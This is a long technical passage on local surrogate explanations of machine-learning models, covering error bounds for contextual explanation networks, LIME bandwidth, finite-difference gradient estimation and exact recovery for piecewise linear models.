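Here μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of a_k/(Cτ), and D(α‖μ) = α ln(α/μ) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − μ)). D is zero at α = μ and grows as α falls below μ, so the probability falls exponentially with the number of samples. Setting α = L/(C²t) and τ = t, then letting t go to infinity, completes the proof.

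### Gaps in the statement and the proof

The theorem's conclusion is true but too weak to show recovery. For any random vector with finite entries, the probability that its length exceeds t goes to zero as t grows. The conclusion therefore holds even for a procedure that ignores the model and always returns (100, 100). For the rural applicant, whose true weights are 0.5 and −1, this procedure's error is always about 142, so the probability of an error above t is zero for every t above 142. A recovery theorem would have to show that the probability of an error above a small, fixed t goes to zero as the samples move closer or become more numerous.

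The condition on the sampling distribution has the same weakness, because every probability distribution satisfies it. Suppose a user draws wholly rural and wholly urban districts with equal probability, and draws the features independently of the district. As the number of samples grows, the surrogate's weights converge to the average, (0.75, −0.75), rather than to the rural weights, (0.5, −1), even though this set-up meets every condition of the theorem.

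The proof also fails in its last step. Let σ² be the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of a_k. With τ = t, the eigenvalue μ equals σ²/(C²t²), which shrinks faster than the threshold α = L/(C²t). The Chernoff bound requires α ≤ μ, which holds only for t ≤ σ²/L. With σ² = 1 and L = 2, the condition fails for t > 0.5, but the proof uses the bound for arbitrarily large t. The probability it is meant to bound is then P(λ_min(M) < Lt), which goes to one as t grows. Ignoring the restriction doesn't help, because D(α‖μ) goes to zero as α and μ do, so the bound tends to d.

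Al-Shedivat and colleagues make another error earlier, where they take the spectral norm of a aᵀ (the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector) to be the length of a, when it is the squared length. For example, a = (3, 4) has length 5, and multiplying a aᵀ by a gives 25a.

This mistake makes the inequality before the cutoff false. Suppose there is a single sample with one feature, a_k = 10, and it comes from a context where the weight is 0.1 higher than at the explained point, with L‖c_k − c0‖ = 0.1 and C = 1. The surrogate's error is 0.1. In the published inequality, λ_min(M) is 100, so the right-hand side is 10 × 0.1/100 = 0.01, which is ten times too small. The inequality also scales incorrectly with the units of the features. Halving every feature doubles the right-hand side but leaves the surrogate's error unchanged.

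Correcting the norm also affects the conclusion. Suppose we keep the cutoff τ fixed instead of letting it grow. The largest possible σ² for samples within the cutoff is C²τ²/d, so with the published threshold and C = 1, the Chernoff bound applies only to errors of at least Ld. For d = 10 and L = 2, this minimum is 20, however small the neighbourhood. With the squared length, the threshold α becomes Lτ/t, and the bound applies to errors above a minimum of Lτd, which shrinks with the neighbourhood.

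One smaller error is easier to fix. The terms ε_x(τ) and ε_c(τ) cover the chance that one particular sample falls beyond the cutoff, but any of the K samples could, so the terms need a factor of K. If each sample has a 0.1% chance of falling outside, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 samples does. A user can avoid the problem by drawing samples only from within a fixed radius.

The error formula also leaves out a term when M is not invertible. When the bank's test system accepted only applications with debt equal to income, the surrogate returned (−0.25, −0.25) instead of (0.5, −1). The missing term, −(I − M⁺M)θ*, accounts for the whole difference. It is the negative of the part of θ* that the samples do not determine. The omission matters little because the later steps treat λ_min(M) = 0 as a failure.

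Al-Shedivat and colleagues repeat the same proof in a later version of the paper, and their 2020 journal version keeps the theorem's wording.

### A bound on the error

The exact formula for θ̂ − θ* is correct when M is invertible, and we can use it to bound the error without any probabilities. Suppose that every sampled context lies within a radius r_c of c0. Then

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ L r_c √( tr M / λ_min(M) ),

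where tr M, the trace of M, is the sum of its diagonal entries. It equals the average squared length of the feature vectors, (1/K) Σ_k ‖a_k‖².

To prove this, write e for the error θ̂ − θ* and v_k for the difference φ(c_k) − φ(c0). By the Lipschitz condition, ‖v_k‖ ≤ L r_c. For any vector u of length 1, the formula for the error gives

uᵀe = (1/K) Σ_k (uᵀM⁻¹a_k)(a_kᵀv_k).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits an average of products. Its square is at most the average square of one factor times the average square of the other. The factor uᵀM⁻¹a_k has average square

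(1/K) Σ_k uᵀM⁻¹a_k a_kᵀM⁻¹u = uᵀM⁻¹MM⁻¹u = uᵀM⁻¹u ≤ 1/λ_min(M).

The factor a_kᵀv_k is at most ‖a_k‖ L r_c in absolute value, so its average square is at most L² r_c² tr M. Multiplying these limits and taking the square root gives

|uᵀe| ≤ L r_c √( tr M / λ_min(M) ).

If e is zero, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise we choose u in the direction of e, so that uᵀe is the length of e, and the proof is complete.

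Suppose there are ten features and the samples are isotropic, meaning they cover every direction equally, so M is m times the identity matrix. Its trace is 10m and its smallest eigenvalue is m, so √(tr M/λ_min(M)) = √10 ≈ 3.16. With L = 2 and r_c = 0.05, the error is at most 2 × 0.05 × 3.16 ≈ 0.32. With the corrected norm, the published argument would give the bound L r_c × tr M/λ_min(M), without the square root, which is 1.0 here.

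The error shrinks in proportion to the context radius. At r_c = 0 it is zero, which agrees with exact recovery at a fixed context. The feature radius does not appear in the formula. Making all the features 100 times larger multiplies both tr M and λ_min(M) by 10,000 and leaves their ratio unchanged. Keeping the context close to c0 therefore reduces the error, while the features can vary as widely as users like. An intercept complicates this because it acts as a feature that always equals 1 and doesn't grow with the others.

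The bound also holds with LIME's distance weights, if the weights add up to one and every average, including M, uses them.

### When the error reaches the bound

No better bound is possible under these assumptions alone, because some samples reach it. In one example, the model has ten features and ten context variables, with φ(c) = θ* + 2(c − c0), so L = 2. The user makes ten queries. In the k-th query, feature k equals 1, all other features equal 0, and the context differs from c0 only in its k-th variable, which is 0.05 higher. The log-odds are then the k-th true coefficient plus 0.1. The surrogate fits all ten predictions perfectly but returns every coefficient 0.1 too high. The error vector has length 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32, exactly the bound.

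The error is this large because the user tests each feature in a different context, where its coefficient is as wrong as it can be. If the user draws the contexts independently of the features, such errors partly cancel out. As the number of samples grows, θ̂ approaches the average of φ(c) over the sampled contexts. That average is within L r_c (0.1 in the example) of θ*, whatever the number of features. Al-Shedivat and colleagues assume this kind of independent sampling but don't use it in their proof.

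### The role of the smallest eigenvalue

Differences between contexts do the most damage when λ_min(M) is small. In the credit model, suppose an analyst knows that the intercept is zero and wants the rural weights, 0.5 and −1. One applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 1 in a wholly rural district. The other has an income of 1.1 and the same debt, in a district with c = 0.1, where the weights are 0.55 and −0.95. Their log-odds are −0.5 and −0.345. With a for the weight on income and b for the weight on debt, the analyst solves

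a + b = −0.5
1.1a + b = −0.345

and gets a = 1.55 and b = −2.05. The weights in the two districts differ by only 0.05 each, but the recovered weights are wrong by 1.05 each. The applicants are so similar that the surrogate attributes the whole effect of the different district to a small difference in income.

If instead one applicant has only income (1, 0) and the other only debt (0, 1), in the same two districts, the analyst gets 0.5 and −0.95, which is almost right. The bounds reflect the difference:

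| Applicants (income, debt) | λ_min(M) | Bound on the error | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) and (1.1, 1) | 0.0012 | 2.98 | 1.48 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Collecting more applicants like the first pair would not help much, because λ_min(M) depends on how varied the applicants are. Correlated features also make λ_min(M) small. If income and debt have equal spread around zero and a correlation of 0.98, the factor √(tr M/λ_min(M)) is 10, compared with 1.4 if they are uncorrelated.

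A user who draws samples at random can use Tropp's matrix Chernoff bound to plan how many to take. If the feature vectors all have the same length and their directions are spread evenly over all d dimensions, the expected value of M is isotropic. The probability that λ_min(M) is at most half of λ_min(E[M]) is then no more than d × 0.858^(K/d). For ten features and 460 samples, this is below 1%. Otherwise, tr M/λ_min(M) is at most 20 and the error in the earlier example is at most 0.45.

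This use of the inequality is sound because the threshold is half the expected eigenvalue, and therefore below it. Once the user has drawn the samples, however, they can compute λ_min(M) directly and don't need a probability. Choosing the queries deliberately can also mean far fewer queries. Ten queries that each vary one feature by the same amount make M isotropic.

### Control over the samples

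Al-Shedivat and colleagues point out that the user draws the samples and is therefore "in total control" of assumptions about the sampling distribution, whereas such assumptions may be unrealistic in ordinary regression on collected data. They add that stronger assumptions about the distribution would give precise rates of convergence, although how fast the error shrinks also depends on the smoothness of the encoder.

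Their point holds for λ_min(M) and r_c, which the user can choose and then check, but not for the Lipschitz constant L, which is a property of the hidden encoder. A user who sees only predictions can compute the factor √(tr M/λ_min(M)), but needs outside information about L to bound the error.

The user also lacks full control over the samples when the features come from the context, as patches of a photograph do. Spreading the features enough to raise λ_min(M) then also increases r_c, so the user has to trade one off against the other.

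Al-Shedivat and colleagues warn that the equivalence between the surrogate's coefficients and the model's "is not guaranteed" for models other than contextual explanation networks. The proof doesn't extend to other models because it starts by writing each prediction's log-odds as a_kᵀφ(c_k), and every later step depends on that form. An ordinary neural network has no encoder output φ(c0) for θ̂ to approach. A surrogate still returns coefficients for such a network, but they have to be compared with a different target, such as the gradient or the best linear fit.

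## How smooth must the model be, and how small the neighbourhood?

The error bound for contextual explanation networks, L r_c √(tr M/λ_min(M)), covers the worst case, in which the user tests each feature in a different context. The error is smaller if the user draws the contexts independently of the features, especially if the encoder is smooth. Shrinking the neighbourhood lowers the bound, but predictions have limited precision, so a very small neighbourhood makes the recovered coefficients worse when a change in the features also changes the coefficients.

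### What the surrogate estimates

With context c_k and feature vector a_k in the k-th sample, the surrogate's coefficients are

θ̂ = M⁻¹ · (1/K) Σ_k a_k a_kᵀ φ(c_k).

Suppose the features stay as they are and we average over the random draws of the contexts. If the contexts are independent of the features, every φ(c_k) has the same mean, φ̄, which is the average of φ over the context neighbourhood. Then

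E[θ̂] = M⁻¹ · (1/K) Σ_k a_k a_kᵀ φ̄ = M⁻¹Mφ̄ = φ̄.

The surrogate's expected coefficients therefore equal the neighbourhood average φ̄ for any set of features that makes M invertible. The difference between φ̄ and φ(c0) is the smoothing bias.

If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, this bias is at most L r_c, and it can be of that order when the encoder has a kink. For example, if a weight equals |c − c0| and the contexts are spread evenly up to r_c on either side of c0, the average weight is r_c/2, although the true weight at c0 is zero.

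A twice-differentiable encoder does better. For a small change δ in the context, Taylor's theorem gives

φ_j(c0 + δ) = φ_j(c0) + ∇φ_j(c0)·δ + remainder, with |remainder| ≤ M2‖δ‖²/2,

where φ_j is the j-th coefficient and M2 bounds its second derivative in every direction. If the sampling is symmetric, so that δ and −δ are equally likely, the linear term averages to zero. The bias in each coefficient is then at most M2 r_c²/2, and halving the radius divides this bound by four.

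The credit model's weights are linear in the urban share, so symmetric sampling causes no bias. For a district with c = 0.4, contexts from 0.2 to 0.6 give the correct weights on average, 0.7 and −0.8. But symmetric sampling is impossible for the wholly rural applicant, because no district has a negative urban share. Contexts from 0 to 0.2 give 0.55 and −0.95 on average, both 0.05 too high.

To see the effect of curvature, suppose the weight on income were 0.5 + 0.5c², which is 0.58 at c = 0.4. Its average is 0.5867 over contexts from 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5817 over contexts from 0.3 to 0.5. Halving the radius cuts the error from 0.0067 to 0.0017.

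The coefficients from a single set of samples also scatter around φ̄, and this scatter shrinks only in proportion to r_c. The user can avoid most of it by submitting each set of features twice, once with the context c0 + δ and once with c0 − δ. The linear terms then cancel within each pair, leaving an error of order r_c² even with few samples.

### Encoders that jump

These results say little about an encoder that switches abruptly between coefficient vectors, as the Uganda model may do in places. Suppose a bank's model uses the rural weights (0.5, −1) below an urban share of 0.41 and the urban weights (1, −0.5) above it. An auditor explains a prediction for a district at 0.4 and samples contexts evenly from 0.3 to 0.5. Of these, 45% lie above the threshold, so the surrogate's expected weights are

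0.55 × (0.5, −1) + 0.45 × (1, −0.5) = (0.725, −0.775).

The model never applies these weights to anyone.

If the jump is at distance s from the explained context and the sampling radius is r_c, the share of samples on the wrong side of the jump is (r_c − s)/(2r_c) when r_c exceeds s, and zero otherwise. With s = 0.01, a radius of 0.02 puts 25% of the samples on the wrong side, while any radius below 0.01 gives exact recovery. For a district exactly at the threshold, the surrogate returns the midpoint of the two vectors at every radius.

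The auditor can usually tell when samples fall on both sides of a jump, because no single set of weights fits all the predictions. If all the samples lie on one side, the surrogate fits perfectly.

### Rounded predictions

If the user can hold the context fixed, the best context radius is zero. The features can still vary widely, so rounding in the predictions hardly matters. Self-explaining networks and ordinary neural networks have only one input, so the user can't hold the context fixed while varying the features. For these networks, a surrogate fitted close to the explained point estimates the gradient from small differences between predictions.

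The simplest such estimate is the forward difference, [f(x + h) − f(x)]/h, where h is the step. Suppose the system reports each prediction with an error of at most η, and the slope of f changes at a rate of at most M2. By Taylor's theorem, f(x + h) − f(x) differs from h f′(x) by at most M2h²/2. The two reporting errors add at most 2η. Dividing by h gives

error ≤ M2h/2 + 2η/h.

The curvature term grows with h and the rounding term shrinks. Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives M2/2 = 2η/h², so the best step is h = 2√(η/M2), and its value is then 2√(M2η). If the system reports four decimal places, η is 0.00005, and with M2 = 1 the best step and the resulting bound are both about 0.014. A step of 0.001 would raise the bound to 0.1.

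Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, derive the same bound, multiplied by √d, for a gradient with d entries. It holds for any bounded error, even one an adversary chooses. They also analyse the central difference, [f(x + h) − f(x − h)]/(2h), whose error is at most M3h²/6 + η/h, where M3 bounds how fast the second derivative changes. With M3 = 1 and f rounded to four decimal places, the best step is 0.053 and the bound is 0.0014, a tenth of the bound for the forward difference.

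On the log-odds scale, rounding matters most for confident predictions. An error of η in a probability p becomes an error of about η/(p(1 − p)) in the log-odds, which is 4η at p = 0.5 and 21η at p = 0.95. With M2 = 1 for the log-odds, the best forward-difference bound rises from 0.028 at p = 0.5 to 0.065 at p = 0.95.

A user who sees only predictions rarely knows M2. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) describes a bisection search that needs only the size of the errors in the predictions to find a step that balances the curvature and rounding errors. In *Interpolation-Based Gradient-Error Bounds for Use in Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions*, Marchetti and Bonvin (2025) compared several strict bounds on the gradient error using examples, found that they tend to be far too conservative, and proposed approximate ones instead.

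Still, no method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose a model's output rises from just above 0.49995 at x = −0.01 to just below 0.50005 at x = 0.01, and is constant outside that range. With M2 = 1, its slope at zero can be almost 0.01. The system returns 0.5000 for every input, both for this model and for its mirror image, whose slope at zero is almost −0.01. Any slope the user reports is therefore wrong by almost 0.01 for at least one of the two models.

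### Random noise

Some systems return a slightly different answer each time, for instance because they add noise to protect their training data. Repeating a query averages out random noise, though it doesn't help against rounding. How quickly the error falls depends on how smooth the model is.

Let β measure smoothness as follows: f differs from a polynomial of degree less than β by at most a constant times |x − x0|^β. For β = 2 the polynomial is a straight line, and for β = 3 it is a parabola. A suitable difference formula with step h cancels every term of the polynomial except the slope. What remains is of order h^β, and dividing by h leaves a bias of order h^(β−1). If the user spends n queries near x0, the noise in the averaged predictions is of order 1/√n, which becomes 1/(h√n) after the division. The two errors balance when

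h^(β−1) = 1/(h√n), so h = n^(−1/(2β)), and the error is of order n^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

This is n^(−1/4) for β = 2 and n^(−1/3) for β = 3. As β grows, it approaches n^(−1/2), the usual rate for estimating an average.

For β = 3, Lam, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators Using Black-Box Function Evaluations*, worked out the constants too. They assume that f stays within a|x − x0|³/6 of its parabola and that the noise has variance at most b. With the best step, the central difference has a worst-case mean squared error of (3a²b²/16)^(1/3) n^(−2/3), and no other weighted sum of the answers has a smaller worst-case error. With a = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 1,000 queries, the best step is 0.24 and the root-mean-square error is at most 0.016.

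### Why no method is faster

We can use Le Cam's two-point method to show that no procedure, however elaborate, can beat this rate. The method extends the argument about the two mirror-image models to random noise. We construct two functions whose slopes at x0 differ but whose values are so similar that we cannot reliably tell them apart from n noisy answers.

Take a smooth function B that is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1, never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and has a positive slope s at zero. Define a bump of width h and height of order h^β:

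g(x) = A h^β B((x − x0)/h).

As h shrinks, the bump's width falls in proportion to h and its height in proportion to h^β, so its distance from its Taylor polynomial stays below the same constant times |x − x0|^β. If A is small enough, g and −g therefore both have the required smoothness for every h. Their slopes at x0 are A s h^(β−1) and −A s h^(β−1).

Now suppose the noise is normal with variance σ². At any input, the expected answers under g and −g differ by at most 2A h^β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions. For two normal distributions with the same variance, it is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². Over n queries, it adds up to at most

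n × (2A h^β)²/(2σ²) = 2nA²h^(2β)/σ².

We choose h to make the KL divergence equal to 1, so h is a constant times n^(−1/(2β)). By a standard inequality, the two error probabilities of any test between the functions add up to at least ½e^(−KL). This is at least 0.18 here, so any test has at least a 9% probability of being wrong under one of the functions.

Any estimate of the slope gives such a test, which chooses g if the estimate is positive and −g otherwise. When the test is wrong, the estimate has the wrong sign or is zero, so its error is at least A s h^(β−1). For one of the two functions, the test is wrong at least 9% of the time. Since h is of order n^(−1/(2β)), this lower bound on the error is of order n^(−(β−1)/(2β)), which matches the rate of the difference formulas.

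Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. The limit on the difference between the expected answers holds at every input, so each query adds at most a fixed amount to the divergence, however it is chosen. *Optimization of Smooth Functions with Noisy Observations* (2018) also uses a lemma of Le Cam's to cover adaptive queries, for the problem of finding a function's minimum.

Lam and colleagues apply the two-point method to β = 3 with the worst possible bump. In the example with 1,000 queries, the two functions have slopes of 0.016 and −0.016 but never differ by more than 0.0037. The average of 1,000 answers has noise of 0.0032, nearly as large as that difference. The central difference has a typical worst-case error of 0.016, and Lam and colleagues' lower bound implies that no method can reduce this error by more than a factor of about three.

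### Samples the user cannot place

An auditor who has only a file of past applications cannot put all n queries close to the explained point. If the samples are spread over a fixed region with d features, the number within distance h of it is proportional to nh^d. The noise term therefore grows to 1/(h√(nh^d)), and balancing it against h^(β−1) gives an error of order n^(−(β−1)/(2β+d)).

The table shows how many times more samples the user needs to halve the error.

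| Smoothness β | Queries placed at will | Random samples, 1 feature | Random samples, 10 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 256 |

If the user can choose where to query the model, extra features raise the error by a constant factor but don't change its rate of convergence, because the user can divide the queries among the features. This is why being able to query the model, rather than only observe it, matters so much for local explanations.

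The advantage comes from knowing the point of interest in advance, as someone explaining a particular prediction does. *Minimax optimality for sequential gradient-free minimization of smooth functions and their derivatives* (Paquier, Tsybakov and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who must search for the point where a derivative is smallest. For a first derivative, the best possible error is of order (log n/n)^((β−1)/(2β+d)), almost the same as the rate for random samples. Queries drawn at random achieve this order, and no strategy for choosing them one at a time improves on it.

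### LIME with a small bandwidth

LIME can query the model anywhere, but its standard version uses this freedom poorly. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest's predictions on a wine data set using different values of the bandwidth σ, which sets the width of LIME's distance weights. At σ = 0.1, every coefficient for one wine was zero. Raising σ from its default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

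They trace the zeros to two design choices. LIME draws its samples without regard to σ, then weights them by distance. For images and text, the samples are also masks that keep or remove each feature entirely, so even the closest one differs from the explained point by a whole feature. With σ = 0.1, a sample at distance 1 has a weight of e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44), while the explained point has a weight of 1. The surrogate then effectively has only one point to fit, which a constant fits perfectly.

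LIME's penalty on large coefficients makes this worse. Errors at the other samples add almost nothing to the loss, but non-zero coefficients still incur the full penalty, so the best fit sets them to zero. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which a version of LIME with a penalty on squared coefficients also collapsed to a constant at small distances, while a version without the penalty did much better.

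Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME, draws the samples at the scale of σ and weights them equally. For tabular data, it adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each feature. For images, it darkens each patch slightly instead of blacking it out. If the model is differentiable, the coefficients approach the gradient as σ approaches zero. The method doesn't work for text, because a word can't be partly removed.

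When each method used its best bandwidth, s-LIME had a higher average R² than LIME in 13 of 14 comparisons on models that are not piecewise constant. For a logistic regression on the Compas data, R² rose from 0.42 with LIME to 1.00 with s-LIME, and the share of truly important features that the explanation found rose from 0.52 to 1.00. For decision trees and random forests, which are piecewise constant, a small bandwidth σ correctly gives a gradient of zero, but this is useless as an explanation. Across three predictions of the same neural network, the best bandwidth ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02.

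Convergence to the gradient assumes exact predictions. If the system rounds them, s-LIME has the same trade-off as a forward difference, so σ should not be arbitrarily small.

A wide neighbourhood can hide features that matter only locally. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found this problem with LIME's default samples for tabular data, which spread as widely as the whole data set. Narrowing the distance weights helped only a little on most of their data sets. On credit data, it raised the surrogate's accuracy score near the explained points from 0.67 to 0.70, while sampling around the nearest point where the classifier changes its decision raised the score to 0.85. But that surrogate describes the decision boundary, where the model's gradient may differ from its gradient at the explained point.

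### Exact recovery for piecewise linear models

ReLU networks are piecewise linear on the log-odds scale, so a surrogate fitted inside one linear region has no bias, but the user doesn't know how large the region is. Cong and colleagues solve this problem with OpenAPI, which uses one more prediction than it needs to determine the coefficients.

1. Start with a radius of r = 1.
2. Draw d + 1 random points within r of the explained point in every coordinate, and query the model at each of them.
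3. Write one linear equation for each of these points and one for the explained point. This gives d + 2 equations for d weights and an intercept.
4. If one set of weights and intercept satisfies all the equations, return it. Otherwise, halve r and go back to step 2.

With more classes, the method pairs the class of interest with each other class and solves one such system per pair, using the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

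For example, suppose a model's log-odds rise with slope 2 up to x = 1 and with slope 0.5 after that, and the explained point is 0.8. The slopes from this point to samples at 0.5 and 1.6 are 2 and 0.875, so no line fits all three predictions. After the method halves the neighbourhood twice, samples at 0.6 and 0.9 both give a slope of 2, which the method returns. With only d + 1 equations, the user would always find a solution but could not tell whether it was wrong.

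Cong and colleagues' theorem is that if the d + 2 equations have a solution, then with probability one it equals the model's own weights and intercept at the explained point. To prove this, we assume a solution exists and leave out one of the random points. The remaining d + 1 points determine the weights and intercept uniquely, because random points almost never lie on a common hyperplane, so the solution doesn't depend on the omitted point. If that point were in a region with different weights or a different intercept, it could satisfy its equation only by lying where the two linear functions agree. That set is at most a hyperplane, and an independently drawn random point lands on it with probability zero. The published proof leaves this independence implicit.

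The explained point needs separate treatment because the user doesn't draw it at random. Cong and colleagues assume that it comes from a continuous distribution, so their guarantee covers almost every explained point, but not all. Suppose f(x) = x except between −0.1 and 0.1, where f zigzags and passes through zero with slope −1. If the explained point is 0 and both samples fall outside the zigzag, all three predictions lie on the line with slope 1, and the method returns 1 instead of −1. This happens 81% of the time at r = 1. If the explained point is 0.01, the model predicts −0.01, not the 0.01 that the line gives, so the method detects the mismatch.

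Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on ReLU networks and on decision trees with a logistic regression in each leaf. The models classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits or clothes. All the samples that OpenAPI accepted lay in the same region as the explained image, and the weights it recovered were closer to the true ones than those of any competing method. OpenAPI needed 6 to 9 rounds on average for the trees and 10 to 11 for the networks. Each round uses 785 new queries, so explaining one prediction of a network takes about 8,000 queries.

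No fixed distance worked equally well everywhere. At 10^(−4), a difference method always stayed within one region of the trees, but it left the network's region for up to 1% of the images. At 10^(−8), the errors of the fixed-distance methods grew again because the computer's arithmetic could no longer resolve the differences between predictions.

Rounding is also the main obstacle to using OpenAPI on a real service. If the service reports four decimal places, the d + 2 equations will usually be slightly inconsistent even within one region, so the method keeps halving the radius until all the predictions round to the same value. Weights of zero then satisfy every equation, and the method returns them as if they were exact. A user could accept small inconsistencies, but the result would no longer be exact, and smooth models would pass the test too.

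The same check works for a contextual explanation network whose encoder always selects a single vector from its dictionary. With d weights and no intercept, d + 1 equations are enough to detect that the sampled contexts lie on both sides of a jump.

### Models with a known Lipschitz constant

Apart from this consistency check, most of these guarantees need a bound on how fast the model or its coefficients change, and predictions alone don't provide one. A developer can build the bound into the model instead. In LiD-GLM, the design by Splittgerber and colleagues that adds a network correction to a linear model, the linear score is

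β0 + β·(x + ν(x)),

where ν is a neural network and β now stands for the vector of linear weights. The developer chooses a cap on the Lipschitz constant of ν. If this constant is L_ν, the gradient of the score differs from β by at most L_ν‖β‖ at every input.

This also limits the error of a surrogate fitted to the score. The surrogate recovers the linear part exactly, so its error comes only from β·ν(x), which changes by at most L_ν‖β‖ per unit of distance. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind the bound for contextual explanation networks then gives

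‖θ̂ − β‖ ≤ L_ν‖β‖ √( tr S / λ_min(S) ),

where S is the covariance matrix of the sampled features and the surrogate includes an intercept. The radius does not appear in this bound. A smaller neighbourhood brings the surrogate closer to the gradient, but the gradient itself can differ from β.

How much the cap guarantees depends on the data. For a model of cars' fuel consumption, Splittgerber and colleagues capped the constant at 0.99 and computed an exact constant of 0.522 for the trained network. The coefficient vector is about 7.4 long, so if the constant refers to Euclidean distance, the gradient can differ from that vector by up to 3.9. The coefficient on horsepower is −2.49, so the bound doesn't guarantee that more horsepower lowers the predicted value for every car. For data on strokes, the best predictions required a cap of about 14, which leaves the coefficients almost unconstrained.

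A cap of this kind on the encoder of a contextual explanation network would give the constant L that the recovery bound requires. A user who sees only predictions would still have to trust the developer's value for L. The cap would not give M2, because a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function changes but not how sharply it bends.

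## Why does it matter where the features are centred?

The error bound for contextual explanation networks, L r_c √(tr M/λ_min(M)), depends on the feature vectors through the second-moment matrix M. Al-Shedivat and colleagues state their theorem for queries to the model at (x_k, c_k), but their proof uses queries at (x_k − x0, c_k), which moves the explained point to the origin. This shift can decide whether the surrogate recovers the model's coefficients, although it wouldn't change the slopes of an ordinary linear regression with an intercept.

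### Two versions of the theorem

An applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 1, and lives in a district with an urban share of 0.4. In that district, the credit model's weights on income and debt are 0.7 and −0.8. Suppose the user raises or lowers each feature by 0.1, in every combination, and lets the urban share vary by up to 0.1. In the proof's version, M is 0.01 times the identity matrix and the bound is 0.10. In the statement's version, M's smallest eigenvalue is still 0.01, but its trace is 17.02 and the bound is 2.9.

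Halving all the changes halves the proof's bound. The statement's bound stays at 2.9, because λ_min(M) falls by a factor of four while the trace hardly changes. The proof's queries therefore allow recovery in a small neighbourhood, but this result doesn't extend to the queries in the statement.

The proof also drops the intercepts and assumes that the feature vectors average to zero, both "without loss of generality". A footnote gives (1, x₁, …, x_d) as the feature vector for logistic regression, but its first entry is always 1 and so cannot average to zero. In the general version of the model, the intercept can also vary with the context, and shifting the features doesn't remove such an intercept.

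### What the shift removes

Write each sampled feature vector as x_k = x0 + u_k. The log-odds are then

x_kᵀφ(c_k) = x0ᵀφ(c_k) + u_kᵀφ(c_k).

The term x0ᵀφ(c_k) is the score the explained applicant would get in district c_k. It varies with the district but not with u_k, so it carries no information about the slope in the features. A query at (x_k − x0, c_k) returns only u_kᵀφ(c_k).

In a district with an urban share of 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and −0.75. The applicant's score there is 2.25, compared with 2 in the original district. Raising income by 0.1 adds another 0.075. The change of district therefore adds more than three times as much to the score as the change in income, whose effect the user wants to measure.

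### Contexts drawn independently of the features

If the user draws contexts independently of the features, the unwanted term is equally likely to accompany a rise or a fall in income. In a surrogate with an intercept, it acts as random noise. Let s be the standard deviation of this noise and r_x the standard deviation of each feature's changes. For one feature with changes that average to zero, the noise adds to the slope an error of

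(average of u_k × noise_k) / (average of u_k²).

With K samples, the numerator is typically about r_x s/√K and the denominator is r_x², so the error is about s/(r_x √K). The noise s is at most ‖x0‖ L r_c, which gives an error of order

‖x0‖ L r_c / (r_x √K)

in each coefficient. A distant origin or a small feature radius therefore makes recovery more expensive. In the example, if the urban share is 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability, the noise is ±0.25 and the error in each coefficient is about 2.5/√K. The table shows how many queries the user needs to reduce it to 0.05.

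| Explained applicant (income, debt) | Change in each feature | Change in urban share | Queries needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 1) | ±0.1 | ±0.1 | 2,500 |
| (4, 1) | ±1 | ±0.1 | 27 |
| (4, 1) | ±0.1 | ±0.01 | 25 |
| (40, 10) | ±0.1 | ±0.1 | 250,000 |

Shrinking the feature and context radii together doesn't help, because their ratio stays the same. With 100 queries and changes of 0.1 in everything, the typical error is 0.25, or about 0.007 if the user shifts the queries.

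### Contexts that move with the features

An auditor who has only a file of real applications may find that incomes are higher in more urban districts. Suppose the urban share rises by 0.1, on average, for each extra unit of income, and is unrelated to debt. For the applicant with income 4 and debt 1, each 0.1 of urban share adds 0.25 to the score. The surrogate attributes this increase to income and returns an income weight of 0.95 instead of 0.7. Neither collecting more applications nor restricting the sample to those more similar to this applicant's corrects the error, as long as income and urban share remain related in the same way.

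Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The auditor can remove it by adding the urban share to the surrogate as a feature. Near the explained point, the surrogate then gives income its correct weight of 0.7 and the urban share a weight of 2.5. This works because the urban share also varies among applicants with the same income and debt.

The same remedy is difficult when the context is a photograph. In the Uganda model of Al-Shedivat and colleagues, a pretrained network turns the satellite images into 4,096 numbers, but the data set has only 642 household clusters, too few for least squares to determine a separate weight for each number.

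### Models with a single input

In a self-explaining network, the features are also the context, so f(x) = φ(x)ᵀx. Let J be the Jacobian of φ, the matrix whose entry J_ij is the rate at which coefficient i changes with feature j. For a small change u, φ(x0 + u) is approximately φ(x0) + Ju, and therefore

f(x0 + u) = x0ᵀφ(x0) + uᵀ[φ(x0) + Jᵀx0] + terms of order ‖u‖².

The coefficients of a surrogate with an intercept, fitted in a shrinking neighbourhood, converge to the gradient, which is the expression in square brackets. The gradient differs from the model's own coefficients by Jᵀx0. This difference doesn't depend on u, so it remains however small the neighbourhood becomes.

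For example, let θ(x) = 1 + 0.5x. At x = 3 the model's coefficient is 2.5. The predictions are 7.105 at 2.9 and 7.905 at 3.1, so the surrogate's slope is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Narrowing the samples to 2.99 and 3.01 also gives 4. The slope exceeds the coefficient by 1.5, which equals Jᵀx0 = 0.5 × 3 because J is 0.5.

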